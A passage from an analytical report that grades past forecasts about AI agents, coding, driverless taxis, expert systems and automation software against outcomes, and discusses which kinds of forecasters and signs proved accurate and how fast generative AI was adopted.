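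Agents that businesses use to serve their customers have spread quickly. Meta said in July that more than a million businesses a week were using its agents to talk to customers or complete sales. Movida, a Brazilian car rental company, has a WhatsApp agent that takes a customer from choosing a car to paying for it in one conversation. Weil had imagined an agent that the customer sends out to deal with businesses, which is a harder job. A company knows exactly which bookings its agent can make and gives it the tools to make them, while a customer's agent has to work with many companies' websites, including features such as drop-down menus.

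### The scores

The table separates technology companies from everyone else, because most of the forecasts didn't.

| Forecast | Due | At technology companies | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman: first agents may join the workforce and change output | End of 2025 | True of Meta's engineers | No effect yet at nine in ten firms |
| Weil: ChatGPT does things in the real world | End of 2025 | Product released in January 2025 | Wide use by consumers still to come in July 2026 |
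| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Largely true of Anthropic by January 2026 | 20% to 40% in January 2026 |
| Amodei: AI may write essentially all code | March 2026 | True of one Anthropic product by January 2026 | Missed |
| Zuckerberg: a mid-level AI engineer | End of 2025 | No agreed test | No agreed test |
| Zuckerberg: AI writes most code | October 2026 | True at Anthropic, unknown at Meta | Probably missed |
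| OpenAI: a research intern | September 2026 | On time, by its own measure | Outside the forecast |

American firms' forecasts of their own AI use have remained accurate. In late 2025 over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were. Their forecasts were less accurate in the third quarter of 2023, when they expected the share of firms using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months and it grew by 14%.

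Firms were much worse at predicting job losses. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organization's workforce over the next year. In 2026, about half that share reported that it had, and 39% expected cuts.

The forecasts of Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, are the hardest to score. Newport quotes him claiming in early 2025 that agents would bring a "digital labor revolution" worth trillions of dollars, without giving a deadline. Benioff also spoke of a billion agents by the end of 2025, but that forecast doesn't define what counts as one agent. A company whose support agent holds 10,000 conversations at once could report one agent or 10,000. If an agent means something like a colleague, a billion would be about one for every four workers worldwide, and 2025 ended far short of that.

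Benioff said in 2025 that agents had let him reduce Salesforce's customer support team from 9,000 people to about 5,000.

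## Which kinds of forecaster have been most accurate

Most of the forecasts so far came from people with something to sell. Researchers have also scored predictions by futurists, government agencies, academics and hobbyists, sometimes hundreds at a time, to see which people and methods are most accurate.

### A hundred innovations by 2000

In 1967 the American military strategist and futurist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight judges with backgrounds in industry and universities rate each forecast from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). About 45 of the 100 passed, with an average rating of 2 or better.

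The judges gave some of their highest ratings to predictions of "pervasive business use of computers" and satellite broadcasts to homes, and their lowest to predictions of human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. Computing and communications did best of the nine fields, partly because words like "pervasive" didn't specify a number.

Fewer than half of the forecasts on Kahn and Wiener's main list came true, far fewer than they had expected. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the forecasts, and Muehlhauser (2016) argues in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* that they meant this literally. They also published a shorter list of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. The most likely of those 25 could have had five-to-one odds in its favor, or an 83% probability, so by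 their estimates everything on the main list should have been more likely than that.

### Whether and when

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) scored 300 technology forecasts and tested whether nine features, such as the method used, affected accuracy. Only the method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference. Short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones, and quantitative forecasts were more accurate than those based on judgment. But the events that experts predicted were the most likely to happen eventually. They concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods at predicting when. Executives who promised driverless taxis fit this pattern, since they were right that the taxis were coming.

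They also found that forecasts about computers and autonomous machines were more accurate than other forecasts, and couldn't explain why. Most of the carmakers' dates for self-driving cars had not yet passed in 2013, so those dates can't have affected the result.

Mullins (2018), one of Fye's co-authors, later repeated the exercise in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* for forecasts made at least ten years ahead, on subjects from population to energy as well as technology. Mullins could check 435 of the 761 usable forecasts, which came from 16 documents. A forecast succeeded if the event happened within 30% of the lead time on either side of the due date, so a ten-year forecast could be up to three years early or late. Honda's 2017 promise of a Level 3 car by 2020 would pass this test, because Honda was three months late and a three-year forecast can be off by about eleven months.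 GM's promise of a driverless taxi service in two years would fail.

About 35% of the 435 forecasts succeeded. Kahn and Wiener's book did slightly better, with 12 successes out of 32, though Mullins drew on parts of the book beyond its list of innovations. The table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each.

| How the forecasters worked | Forecasts scored | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
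| Extending trends in data | 80 | 48% |
| Judging trends without much data | 37 | 41% |
| Models | 109 | 38% |
| Games and scenarios | 133 | 30% |
| Asking experts | 61 | 16% |

Nearly all of the expert forecasts behind the 16% figure came from a single 1964 report by the research institute RAND. Some of its predictions were strange, such as that soldiers would have a light, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984, although the bazooka dated from 1942. Half of the successful forecasts based on trends in data came from one NASA report. The ranking of methods is therefore partly a ranking of a few documents, and the exact percentages are unreliable. The general advantage of data over opinion is better supported, because Fye and colleagues had already found it in a separate set of forecasts.

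Mullins found no real difference in accuracy between ten-year forecasts and those of more than twenty years. Economic forecasts were the least accurate, at 18%, compared with 37% for technology forecasts.

### Are experts better than amateurs?

An older study, *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976), compared Americans' predictions from that period with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. General technical expertise made little difference to accuracy, and expertise in the particular subject made none. People were also significantly worse at predicting a technology's effects than the technology itself, much as Hinton was with radiologists.

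*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), the study usually cited on AI forecasts, collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. It reported that experts contradicted one another and that their predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. The second finding is wrong. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) traced it to a mistake in building and reading a spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agree.

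The same collection is better known for the finding that people most often predicted AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years. That range suits forecasters because it is near enough to interest people but too far away for anyone to check the prediction soon.

AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* suggests that published dates might be too early because optimists are more likely to become AI experts and optimistic predictions are more likely to get published. Both effects could occur even if forecasters were honest and had nothing to sell. They would also affect vendors' forecasts, in addition to commercial motives.

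### The 2025 survey

In December 2024 the AI Digest, a website that explains AI to the public, opened a survey asking people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group, worked with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project to analyze the 421 responses. Most respondents found the survey through the AI Digest's posts and newsletter. Nearly three-quarters had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. The group was unusually bullish, with half expecting machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

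The forecasts covered scores on five benchmarks. RE-Bench consists of machine learning research problems, scored so that a strong human solution gets 1. SWE-bench Verified uses real software bugs, Cybench uses hacking competitions, OSWorld uses everyday computer tasks, and FrontierMath uses very hard mathematics problems.

| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Outcome | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
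| RE-Bench | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.92 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.32 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.21 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.02 |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 1.9 |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 0.31 |

The benchmark forecasts are impressive for such a fast-moving field, though some respondents had an advantage. OpenAI announced a new model, o3, while the survey was open, and the best FrontierMath score jumped from 2% to 24%, so anyone who answered after that had much less progress left to predict. On Cybench, many respondents wrongly expected AI companies to be reluctant to publish high hacking scores.

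Respondents gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the chemical, biological and nuclear risk from its models to "high", but it did. They correctly predicted that it would raise its ratings for cybersecurity and for models acting autonomously.

The big error was in the revenue forecasts, which were too low. Revenue here is annualized, or one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure, which was OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The three companies' combined revenue at the end of that year was nearer $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling from the right starting point would have given $19.2 billion. Revenue instead grew almost fivefold, to $30.4 billion.

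The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who came third, reviewed her answers on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She had been too optimistic about every benchmark except FrontierMath, and her revenue forecast of about $17 billion was too low. She noted that this reversed the conventional wisdom that people underestimate test scores and overestimate how useful the models will be.

Cotra then forecast $110 billion for December 2026, which looks about right. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (December 2026), and Anthropic's was around $65 billion in September. The sum is rough because Anthropic counts sales through partners in full and OpenAI doesn't, according to Axios' *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (October 2026).

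Respondents who expected machines to outperform people by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than other respondents did, but the two groups were about equally accurate.

### Superforecasters

Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recounts that in the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected Cold War analysts disagreed about how the conflict was going. Tetlock spent years testing such experts' predictions, and later ran forecasting tournaments open to the public. He called the people who kept finishing near the top superforecasters, and most of them were not specialists in the subjects they forecast. They had shown their skill on questions about politics and world events, usually ones that would be settled within about a year.

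Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared superforecasters with AI experts, company leaders and the public over about 18 months. Many of the forecasts came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a recurring survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (Good Judgment, *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*). Todd also joined the panel in August 2025.

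According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd 32%, most others lower | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems), end of 2026 | Todd 23%, most others lower | 53% by the end of 2025 |
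| Longest task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Most said 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most said 4% | 5.7% |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90bn | $100bn by July 2026 |
| AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize problems | AI researchers, about 2054 | September 2026 |

The task lengths in the third row are the times a skilled person would need, as measured by the evaluation group METR. The last row comes from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The Millennium Prize problems are seven mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. AI solved the one about fluid flow less than two years after the survey, about 28 years earlier than the typical researcher had predicted. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former chief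 executive of Google, predicted progress of this kind, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the idea "pure fantasy". Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

Todd blames two habits for his own low forecasts. In early 2025 nobody knew whether AI's faster progress since 2024 would last, so he guessed somewhere between the new rate and the old one. He also thought in percentage points when he should have thought in multiples. Suppose a model's score doubles every six months from 2%. After two years it reaches 32%, but someone who had watched it go from 2% to 4% and added two points every half-year would have predicted 10%. (Scores can't keep doubling as they near 100%, of course.)

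The superforecasters' habit of discounting dramatic change probably hurt their accuracy here. Forecasters with that habit usually win tournaments about world events, because in any given year most potential wars don't break out and most governments don't fall. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) covers an analysis of about a million questions on four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events occurred, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

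Future comparisons can include AI forecasters. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that ten professionals from the forecasting site Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, down from about 20 points in spring 2025. The latest lead is not statistically significant.

### The choice of questions

Todd wrote in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030, and readers accused him of believing AI companies' hype. So he has some interest in finding that the hype was justified, although he is frank about his own wrong predictions. Even if every score is right, his conclusion depends a good deal on which questions he used.

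Nearly all of them are about test results, mathematics or AI companies' sales. Companies can raise a model's score on a mathematics test without waiting for hospitals, regulators or IT departments. Most forecasters expected no large effect on output or employment across the whole economy by now, and Todd agrees that they were right.

Todd's publication date also favors his conclusion, because he published in October 2026 and several of the forecasts weren't due until December. By October, events could already have exceeded a forecast that was too low, but a forecast that was too high couldn't be proved wrong until its due date. Todd's own median forecast for the leading AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion. In October he said only that it might prove too optimistic. If it covers just OpenAI and Anthropic, it is now about twice the likely figure.

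The misses are also correlated. Unexpectedly fast improvement in models raised the mathematics, programming and task-length results together, just as one unsolved problem made eighteen forecasts about self-driving cars wrong.

Bold predictions lead to the opposite conclusion. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades "the loudest public predictions about AI". By 4 September, only one of its five settled forecasts had come true, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The four failures include Hinton's forecast about radiologists, Amodei's about code and Altman's about agents joining the workforce. Counting Altman's as a failure is harsh because he said "may", but without it the score would still be one out of four.

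A right-or-wrong verdict also doesn't show how far off a forecast was. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of forecasts, gives the verdict "False" to one by Aidan McLau, who put a 60% chance on an OpenAI model solving a Millennium problem in 2025. AI solved one nine months after his deadline, so he was far closer than the researchers who predicted 2054.

Todd's rule is that whatever company leaders say will happen in six months will happen in six to 18. The rule works for Amodei's forecast if only Anthropic's code counts, since that came true about ten months after he spoke. It fails for everyone else's code, as far as anyone could tell in January 2026. It fails badly for Musk, because even tripling his lead time would have put his million robotaxis on the road by the middle of 2024. The rule describes AI companies' forecasts about AI models in 2025 and 2026, and there is no reason to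 expect it to hold much more widely.

### Brooks as the skeptic

Rodney Brooks has graded his own predictions every January since 2018. He says they held up pretty well, though he was a little too optimistic overall. He counts none of the executives' eighteen overdue predictions as fulfilled.

Much of this success comes from how he worded his predictions. In 17 of the 18 in his table about cars and driverless services, he made the safer kind of claim, giving only an earliest date or saying that the event won't happen before 2050. Only one gives a latest date. He predicted that a major city would ban human drivers from a sizable area by 2031, and he now says this is "in grave danger". Still, saying in 2018 that the executives were wrong took some courage, and he gave specific years.

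Brooks's forecast that fewer than fifty of the hundred biggest American cities would have driverless taxis before 2028 is a better test, because Waymo is trying to expand to more cities. He marked it correct in July 2026, 18 months early, because he expected Waymo to reach ten cities that year and couldn't see it growing fivefold in 2027. Waymo had reached 14 metropolitan areas by September and has 15 more planned. He underestimated its growth, but Waymo would still be well short of fifty cities if it completed all its planned launches.

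Brooks's most disputed forecast is that a driverless taxi service would arrive no earlier than 2032. He argues that it shouldn't be marked wrong, because Waymo uses remote staff and because the forecast specified arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points, as with Uber or an ordinary taxi. He took about two dozen Waymo rides in San Francisco in 2025, and says the car chose where to collect him and rarely stopped right at his house. He also describes blocking a Waymo on foot as it tried three times to squeeze past a truck unloading a heavy pallet on his steep street. The car eventually turned around, he assumes with help from a person.

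The drop-off argument is stronger because it relies on the forecast's wording. Still, a taxi that stops a short walk from the door is a small shortfall, and the forecast allowed for a service limited to part of a city. The argument about remote staff is hard to sustain now that Brooks accepts Waymo-style services for the fifty-city forecast. He objects to remote staff in the case where accepting them would make his prediction wrong.

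Other items raise similar doubts. In 2018 he predicted that a "next big thing" beyond deep learning, the many-layered neural networks behind most modern AI, would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He counts language models as that next big thing, though he admits that he was lucky with the date and had no idea what the thing would be. But language models are deep learning, and he describes them in his own scorecard as built from the same networks with many more layers. He has also been too dismissive of Tesla, writing in January 2026 that it was "not on a path to becoming a real service". Its growth later that year suggests otherwise.

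A forecaster's scorecard covers only the predictions they made. Brooks made no forecast about how often SpaceX would launch its Falcon 9 rocket, and says he certainly didn't foresee launches growing 38% a year for eight years, but this omission doesn't lower his score. He also nearly predicted in 2018 that bitcoin would fall to $200, but left it out because he knew nothing about the market. That restraint improved his record too, and more forecasters should copy it.

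### Early on the roads, late on the models

The executives expected driverless cars too early, while superforecasters and AI researchers expected AI's recent results too late. The record doesn't consistently show optimistic insiders and pessimistic outsiders, with the truth in between.

| Forecasters | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Car and technology executives, 2010s | Driverless cars | Too early, usually by years |
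| AI company leaders, 2025 | AI writing code at AI companies | Too early by months |
| AI company leaders, 2025 | AI writing code elsewhere | Less than half the forecast share in January 2026 |
| Gartner, 2018–2020 | Spending on RPA software | 8% to 27% above forecast |
| Gartner, 2018 | Service work done by chatbots | About a tenth of forecast |
| 2025 survey respondents | AI benchmark scores | Close on three, too low on two |
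| 2025 survey respondents | AI companies' revenue | Almost twice the forecast |
| Superforecasters | AI capability and revenue | Too low |

Accuracy seems to have depended at least as much on what people were forecasting as on who they were. In the same year, Gartner's forecasts were too low for one kind of office software and about ten times too high for another. AI company leaders were nearly right about their own engineers but much too early about everyone else's. Forecasts of what a machine can do have recently been too low, and forecasts of how much work other organizations will hand over to it have usually been too high. Wise's study found a similar split for the years before 1940, when people predicted new technology better than its effects.

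Revenue forecasts don't fit this division, because enthusiasts have missed in both directions. Analysts in 1985 forecast about five times the expert system sales that vendors achieved, while the bullish respondents to the 2025 survey forecast about half of AI companies' actual revenue. Both groups were guessing how fast a young market would grow.

The direction of forecasters' errors can also change over time. Open Philanthropy (2023) mentions a 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. The underestimates of 2025 may therefore reflect an unusual 18 months more than a lasting tendency among outsiders.

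Motives still matter, though their effect is hard to separate from that of the subject. Musk could use an early date to sell software, while a superforecaster gains nothing from one. The fairest comparison would have both kinds of forecaster answer the same questions, and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel comes close to that for AI. Its specialists beat its generalists, contrary to what Tetlock's tournaments might have suggested.

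## Which signs separated accurate predictions from hype

A forecaster's profession and motives explain only part of the record, so a reader in 1985 or 2018 would have needed other signs to judge forecasts by. The table lists thirteen forecasts from the five cases. A ratio below 1 means the forecast was too high.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Due | Outcome | Ratio or slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPUT, 1985 | $685m spent on expert systems and tools | 1990 | $150m in vendors' sales, 1993 | 0.22 |
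| Ford, 2016 | Cars with no steering wheel in ride services, in large numbers | 2021 | Ford gave up on its self-driving partner in 2022 | Never arrived |
| Honda, 2017 | Level 3 car on the market | 2020 | March 2021, 100 cars | 3 months late |
| Waymo and Jaguar, 2018 | Up to 20,000 Jaguars | About 2022 | 4,000 cars of all models, October 2026 | About 4 years late so far |
| Gartner, 2018 | AI handles 20% of customer service interactions | 2020 | 1.6%, 2022 | 0.08 |
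| Gartner, 2018 | $2.4bn spent on RPA software | 2022 | $2.6bn | 1.08 |
| Musk, 2019 | Over a million robotaxis | End of 2020 | About 1,300, December 2026 | 6 years late so far |
| Forrester, 2022 | $6bn spent on RPA software | 2025 | $3.9bn | 0.65 |
| Waymo, by January 2025 | Service in Austin and Atlanta | End of 2025 | Opened in both | On time |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | 20% to 40% at most firms, January 2026 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
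| Waymo, October 2025 | A million rides a week | End of 2026 | 500,000 to 680,000 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | An AI research intern | September 2026 | Announced that month | On time, by its own measure |
| US firms, late 2025 | 22% will use AI in six months | Mid-2026 | Just over 21% | Just over 0.95 |

Five of the thirteen predictions came true or nearly did: Honda's car, Gartner's RPA figure, Waymo's two cities, OpenAI's intern, and the firms' forecast of their own AI use. The other eight missed by about a third or more, or by years.

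### Measured use or a demonstration

Forecasts that extend a record of actual use deserve more trust than forecasts based on demonstrations. A product with 500 paying customers has already been approved by 500 purchasing departments, a step that a demonstration doesn't involve.

Four forecasts in the table did this: both RPA forecasts, Waymo's million rides and the firms' forecast. Only two came true, but none was off by more than half. All eight RPA forecasts scored earlier had ratios between 0.65 and 1.27. The very large errors were in forecasts without such a record. In 2018, for example, Waymo and Jaguar Land Rover forecast a fleet of 20,000 self-driving I-PACEs before testing had begun, which Jaguar Land Rover said would happen later that year.

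INPUT had sales figures in 1985, but they covered barely a year and came from vendor interviews, periodicals and government reports. A short record is a risky basis for forecasting fast growth, because errors in the growth rate compound. International Resource Development's 1983 forecast for AI required growth of about 61% a year for ten years. If real growth had been 51%, the market would have reached only 53% of the forecast. Over two years, the same error would have left it at 88% of the forecast.

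The starting figure can be wrong too. Harmon forecast in Cutter Information Corp.'s newsletter that 7,000 mid-sized expert system tools would be sold in 1989, up from 4,500 the year before. He later found that the 4,500 included European sales and that American sales were about 3,500. The same growth rate applied to 3,500 would have given about 5,400, so the wrong starting figure accounts for roughly 1,600 of his 2,500-unit error.

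Good records can also mislead. Waymo's rides had been doubling about every six and a half months, and then its cars lost access to freeways. Records also omit products that don't exist yet. In August 2022, AI handled 1.6% of contact center interactions, and nobody could have predicted from that figure that customers would soon take their problems to ChatGPT.

### A limited place or task

Three of the four forecasts that named a limited place or task came true, compared with two of the other nine. Honda promised a car that could drive itself in traffic jams, Waymo named two cities, and OpenAI promised a research assistant for its own staff. Narrow jobs contain fewer rare events, and the forecaster often controls most of the remaining steps. Amodei's forecast would also have been much more accurate if he had limited it to Anthropic.

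Ford is the exception. Its announcement limited its driverless cars to geo-fenced areas, which have a fixed boundary that the car doesn't leave. According to *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021* (Durbin, 2016), the cars would start in ride services and be sold to consumers later. Ford was planning much the same business that Waymo runs now. But Ford had no driverless service anywhere in 2016, so the boundary only made a very hard problem somewhat easier.

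Narrow forecasts are also less useful. Honda's was accurate, but the company leased only 100 of the cars, and a carmaker or taxi driver would have learned almost nothing from the forecast about the next ten years.

### How often people step in

Brooks watches the rate of human intervention in driverless taxis because it affects profits. A published rate would also show anyone checking a forecast how far the system is from working without human help.

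It is hard to test whether disclosing how often people had to step in was a sign of an accurate prediction, because hardly any company published such a figure when it made its forecast. Cruise acknowledged its remote help only after its service had collapsed. OpenAI disclosed that people had stepped in on more than half of its agents' longer successful tasks, but only when it announced the result. Waymo's figures are public because California requires them, yet Waymo still set a target for rides that it will almost certainly miss. Gartner's RPA forecasts were accurate without any count of how often staff had to repair the scripts.

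The figures are also easy to misread. Volunteers recorded a critical disengagement about every 340 miles in Tesla's software in 2025, while Waymo's cars in California stopped for remote assistance about every 200 miles in 2026. These numbers don't show that Tesla was ahead, because its drivers were taking over to avoid danger, while Waymo's cars had stopped by themselves to request advice. An intervention rate is useful only if the company also explains what counts as an intervention.

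### Numbers and dates

There isn't much evidence that forecasters who give a number and a date are more careful, even though this makes it easier to prove them wrong. Every forecast in the table has a due date and something to check, and most failed, including Musk's prediction of a million robotaxis by the end of 2020.

Vague forecasts often get better marks. Harmon admitted that the 1989 predictions he had marked highly were "pretty general and rather conservative". He resolved to be bolder for 1990 and hoped to get 75% right. He predicted, for example, that the term "expert systems" would almost disappear by the end of that year, replaced by "knowledge-based systems", but people still use the older term.

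Numbers and dates make a forecast easier to check, but not more likely to be true. They can also do harm, because a precise figure is easy to repeat. Gartner's 2011 brochure gave a figure of 85% of customer relationships, and people were still repeating it ten years later with a different meaning.

### Earlier dates kept

Companies that have met their dates probably know how long their work takes. In January 2026 Brooks used this sign to make a forecast of his own. Waymo had opened in Austin and Atlanta as promised, and on the strength of that record he gave it a good chance of opening in Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando during 2026. All five were open by September. (The list overlaps with the ten cities discussed earlier only in Miami and Dallas. Together the two lists name 13 cities, and Waymo had opened in eight of them.)

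He was less successful with Tesla, which he wrote off in the same post because of its terrible record. Tesla then met its target for new areas in 2026. Few people had reason to believe this target after so many missed dates, but Tesla's cars were already carrying passengers by then, and adding cities was a much smaller step.

A company's record on one kind of prediction is also a poor guide to its accuracy on another. Waymo keeps its promises about opening cities, where it does most of the work itself, but it missed its target for cars and is missing its target for rides, which depend on customers and regulators. Gartner's 2018 forecasts for RPA and chatbots also differed in accuracy.

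A forecaster who repeats a missed number deserves particular suspicion. After vendors sold far fewer than the 400 mainframe tools Harmon had forecast for 1989, he predicted that sales would "easily reach 400" by the end of 1990.

### Money that depends on the date

Phillips writes that AI companies in the 1980s had no reason to slow the hype, because it brought them customers and funding. It also helped several of them go public. In 1986, projections for the 1990 AI market ranged from $2 billion, in the magazine Financial World, to $12 billion, from Arthur D. Little. Actual revenue averaged about $400 million, a fifth of the lowest projection. The sixfold gap was a warning sign at the time, since at least one of the projections had to be badly wrong.

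The four leading expert system start-ups had raised about $72 million by 1986, some of it from large companies that might also buy the product. Ford invested in Inference and General Motors in Teknowledge, and Carnegie Group used its corporate investors as test sites. Orders from such companies may reflect the investors' curiosity more than demand in the wider market.

This sign is of limited use because almost everyone in the industry is raising money. Waymo announced a $16 billion investment along with its expansion plans for 2026, and it has carried out many of those plans. OpenAI needed investors when it forecast its research intern. Gartner sold no chatbots, yet its chatbot forecast has the lowest ratio in the table.

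It seems more useful to ask the narrower question of whether the company is already charging customers for the promised feature. Tesla did this for years with its driving software. A company that already has the customer's money loses less by delaying, which may help explain why Musk could go on promising "next year". But Tesla is the only company in the table that did this, so the evidence is one company's very bad record.

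### The cost of a mistake

According to a rule in Brooks (2025), *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale; Robot Demo Videos are Not Sufficient*, a robot needs more than ten years of steady improvement after its laboratory demonstration before it works 99.9% of the time. Each additional nine takes ten more years, so reaching 99.99% takes more than twenty.

Even a 99.9% success rate would be poor for a taxi service. Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in California in September, so one failure per thousand would mean roughly 360 bad rides a week. A programmer whose coding agent failed that often would hardly notice, because the programmer could run it again. Consistent with this, coding agents spread quickly through software companies, while driverless cars have needed well over a decade of work and still can't use California's freeways.

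Chatbots are an exception to this rule. A wrong answer about returning shoes does very little harm, so chatbots should have taken over customer service early. They failed because they couldn't solve enough problems, and most customers who tried one didn't want to use it again. A product is easier to put on sale when its mistakes do little harm, but people still have to find it useful.

Brooks's rule is also based on machines that handle physical objects, and software agents have been improving much faster than one nine of reliability every ten years. It works better as a warning about cars and robots than as a general law.

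### Brooks's four time scales

In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026), Brooks gave rough lengths for the four time scales that he thinks forecasters switch between without noticing.

- **Research.** New ideas take ten to twenty years to produce solid laboratory demonstrations, and sometimes far longer. The first computational models of neurons date from 1943, but neural networks didn't take over image labelling until 2012.
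- **Hype.** This can take months. Brooks saw no advertisements for AI agents on San Francisco's buses in mid-2025, and a year or so later it was hard to find an AI advertisement there about anything else.
- **Deployment at scale.** Software typically takes 20 years or more, even though copies cost nothing to make, because companies are slow to change how they work. Hardware takes longer. Brooks heard a talk about a car driving itself on a German freeway in 1987, and he still considers the number of driverless taxis tiny.
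- **Economic change.** Brooks says that the technologies that reshaped the world's economy, such as electricity in the home and container shipping, each took more than 50 years of continuous use at scale.

The jumping often starts just after a laboratory success. Researchers then find an improvement every six months or so, and Brooks says it feels as if the ground is shaking. Observers may assume that companies will adopt the technology just as quickly and that the economy will follow. Hinton jumped from the first scale straight to the fourth in his forecast about radiologists. Ford predicted that it would go from research to deployment in five years, though it hadn't finished the research.

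The argument explains a lot of the table, but it is hard to refute. Each scale has a lower limit and no upper one, so slow adoption always fits. Brooks also chooses his examples selectively. Unix, the operating system that began at Bell Labs in 1969, and its free descendant Linux took decades to become dominant, but other software spread much faster. His 2025 slides list self-driving cars four times among past hype cycles, starting in 1987. The fourth wave, which began around 2010, produced driverless taxis, so a history of premature excitement doesn't prove that the latest excitement is premature.

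### Is adoption faster now?

One of Brooks's readers objected in a comment that cars took 50 years to become commonplace, but the cycles seem to be getting shorter, and generative AI might need only ten. Brooks replied, without offering any figures, that everyone in his examples had made the same "this time is different" mistake, and that the only reason to believe it was the wish to be special.

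The St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) compares how fast Americans adopted three technologies, counting from the first mass-market version of each: the IBM PC in August 1981, the commercial internet in April 1995 and ChatGPT in November 2022. The latest figure for generative AI comes from *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026), a quarterly series on adults aged 18 to 64.

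| | Time to reach about 20% | Time to reach about 40% | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | 3 years | 12 years | 66% after 20 years |
| Internet | 2 years | 5 years | 75% after 20 years |
| Generative AI | No figure | Under 2 years | 62% after 3½ years |

In three and a half years, generative AI reached almost the share that personal computers took 20 years to reach. That is faster than the 20 years Brooks gave for software, and the reader had a better argument than Brooks acknowledged.

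Generative AI spread quickly partly because the internet and billions of devices were already in place. A personal computer was expensive in 1981, while anyone with a phone could open ChatGPT for free. It will be hard for robots or cars to spread the same way. The speed also depends on the starting date. Measured from the first neural networks, generative AI would look like one of Brooks's slow technologies.

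Growth has also steadied. Bick and colleagues report that the share rose from 44.6% in the third quarter of 2024 to 54.5% a year later, and from 51.9% to 61.8% between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. Both gains are about ten percentage points a year, after a rise of more than 40 points in the first two years.

Adoption estimates also vary by source. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts adoption in the United States at 28.3%, about half the quarterly survey's figure for late 2025. By that estimate, generative AI adoption after three years would still be ahead of the personal computer's but only about level with the internet's, which rose from roughly 20% to 40% between its second and fifth years.

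The larger problem is that the quarterly series counts anyone who says they use generative AI as having adopted it, however rarely they use it. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026) reports that only about a quarter of users, or roughly 15% of adults, use it every day. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) found that AI assisted between 1% and 7% of all work hours in late 2024. Workers reported saving time equal to 1.4% of total hours, or about 34 minutes in a 40-hour week if spread equally across all workers.

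Firms are adopting AI even more slowly. Allen found that the share using it grew by 68% in the year to September 2025 but remained well under a fifth. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that when executives in seven countries looked three years ahead in mid-2026, only 4% of firms on net expected to go from using no AI to using some.

Brooks's reader was right about people trying the technology, and Brooks has been right so far about its effect on the economy. A forecast that half of American adults would use generative AI by the end of 2025 would have come true, but a forecast that it would do half of their work would have been far off. Someone who confused Brooks's time scales might have treated the two forecasts as the same.

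### Why planners run late

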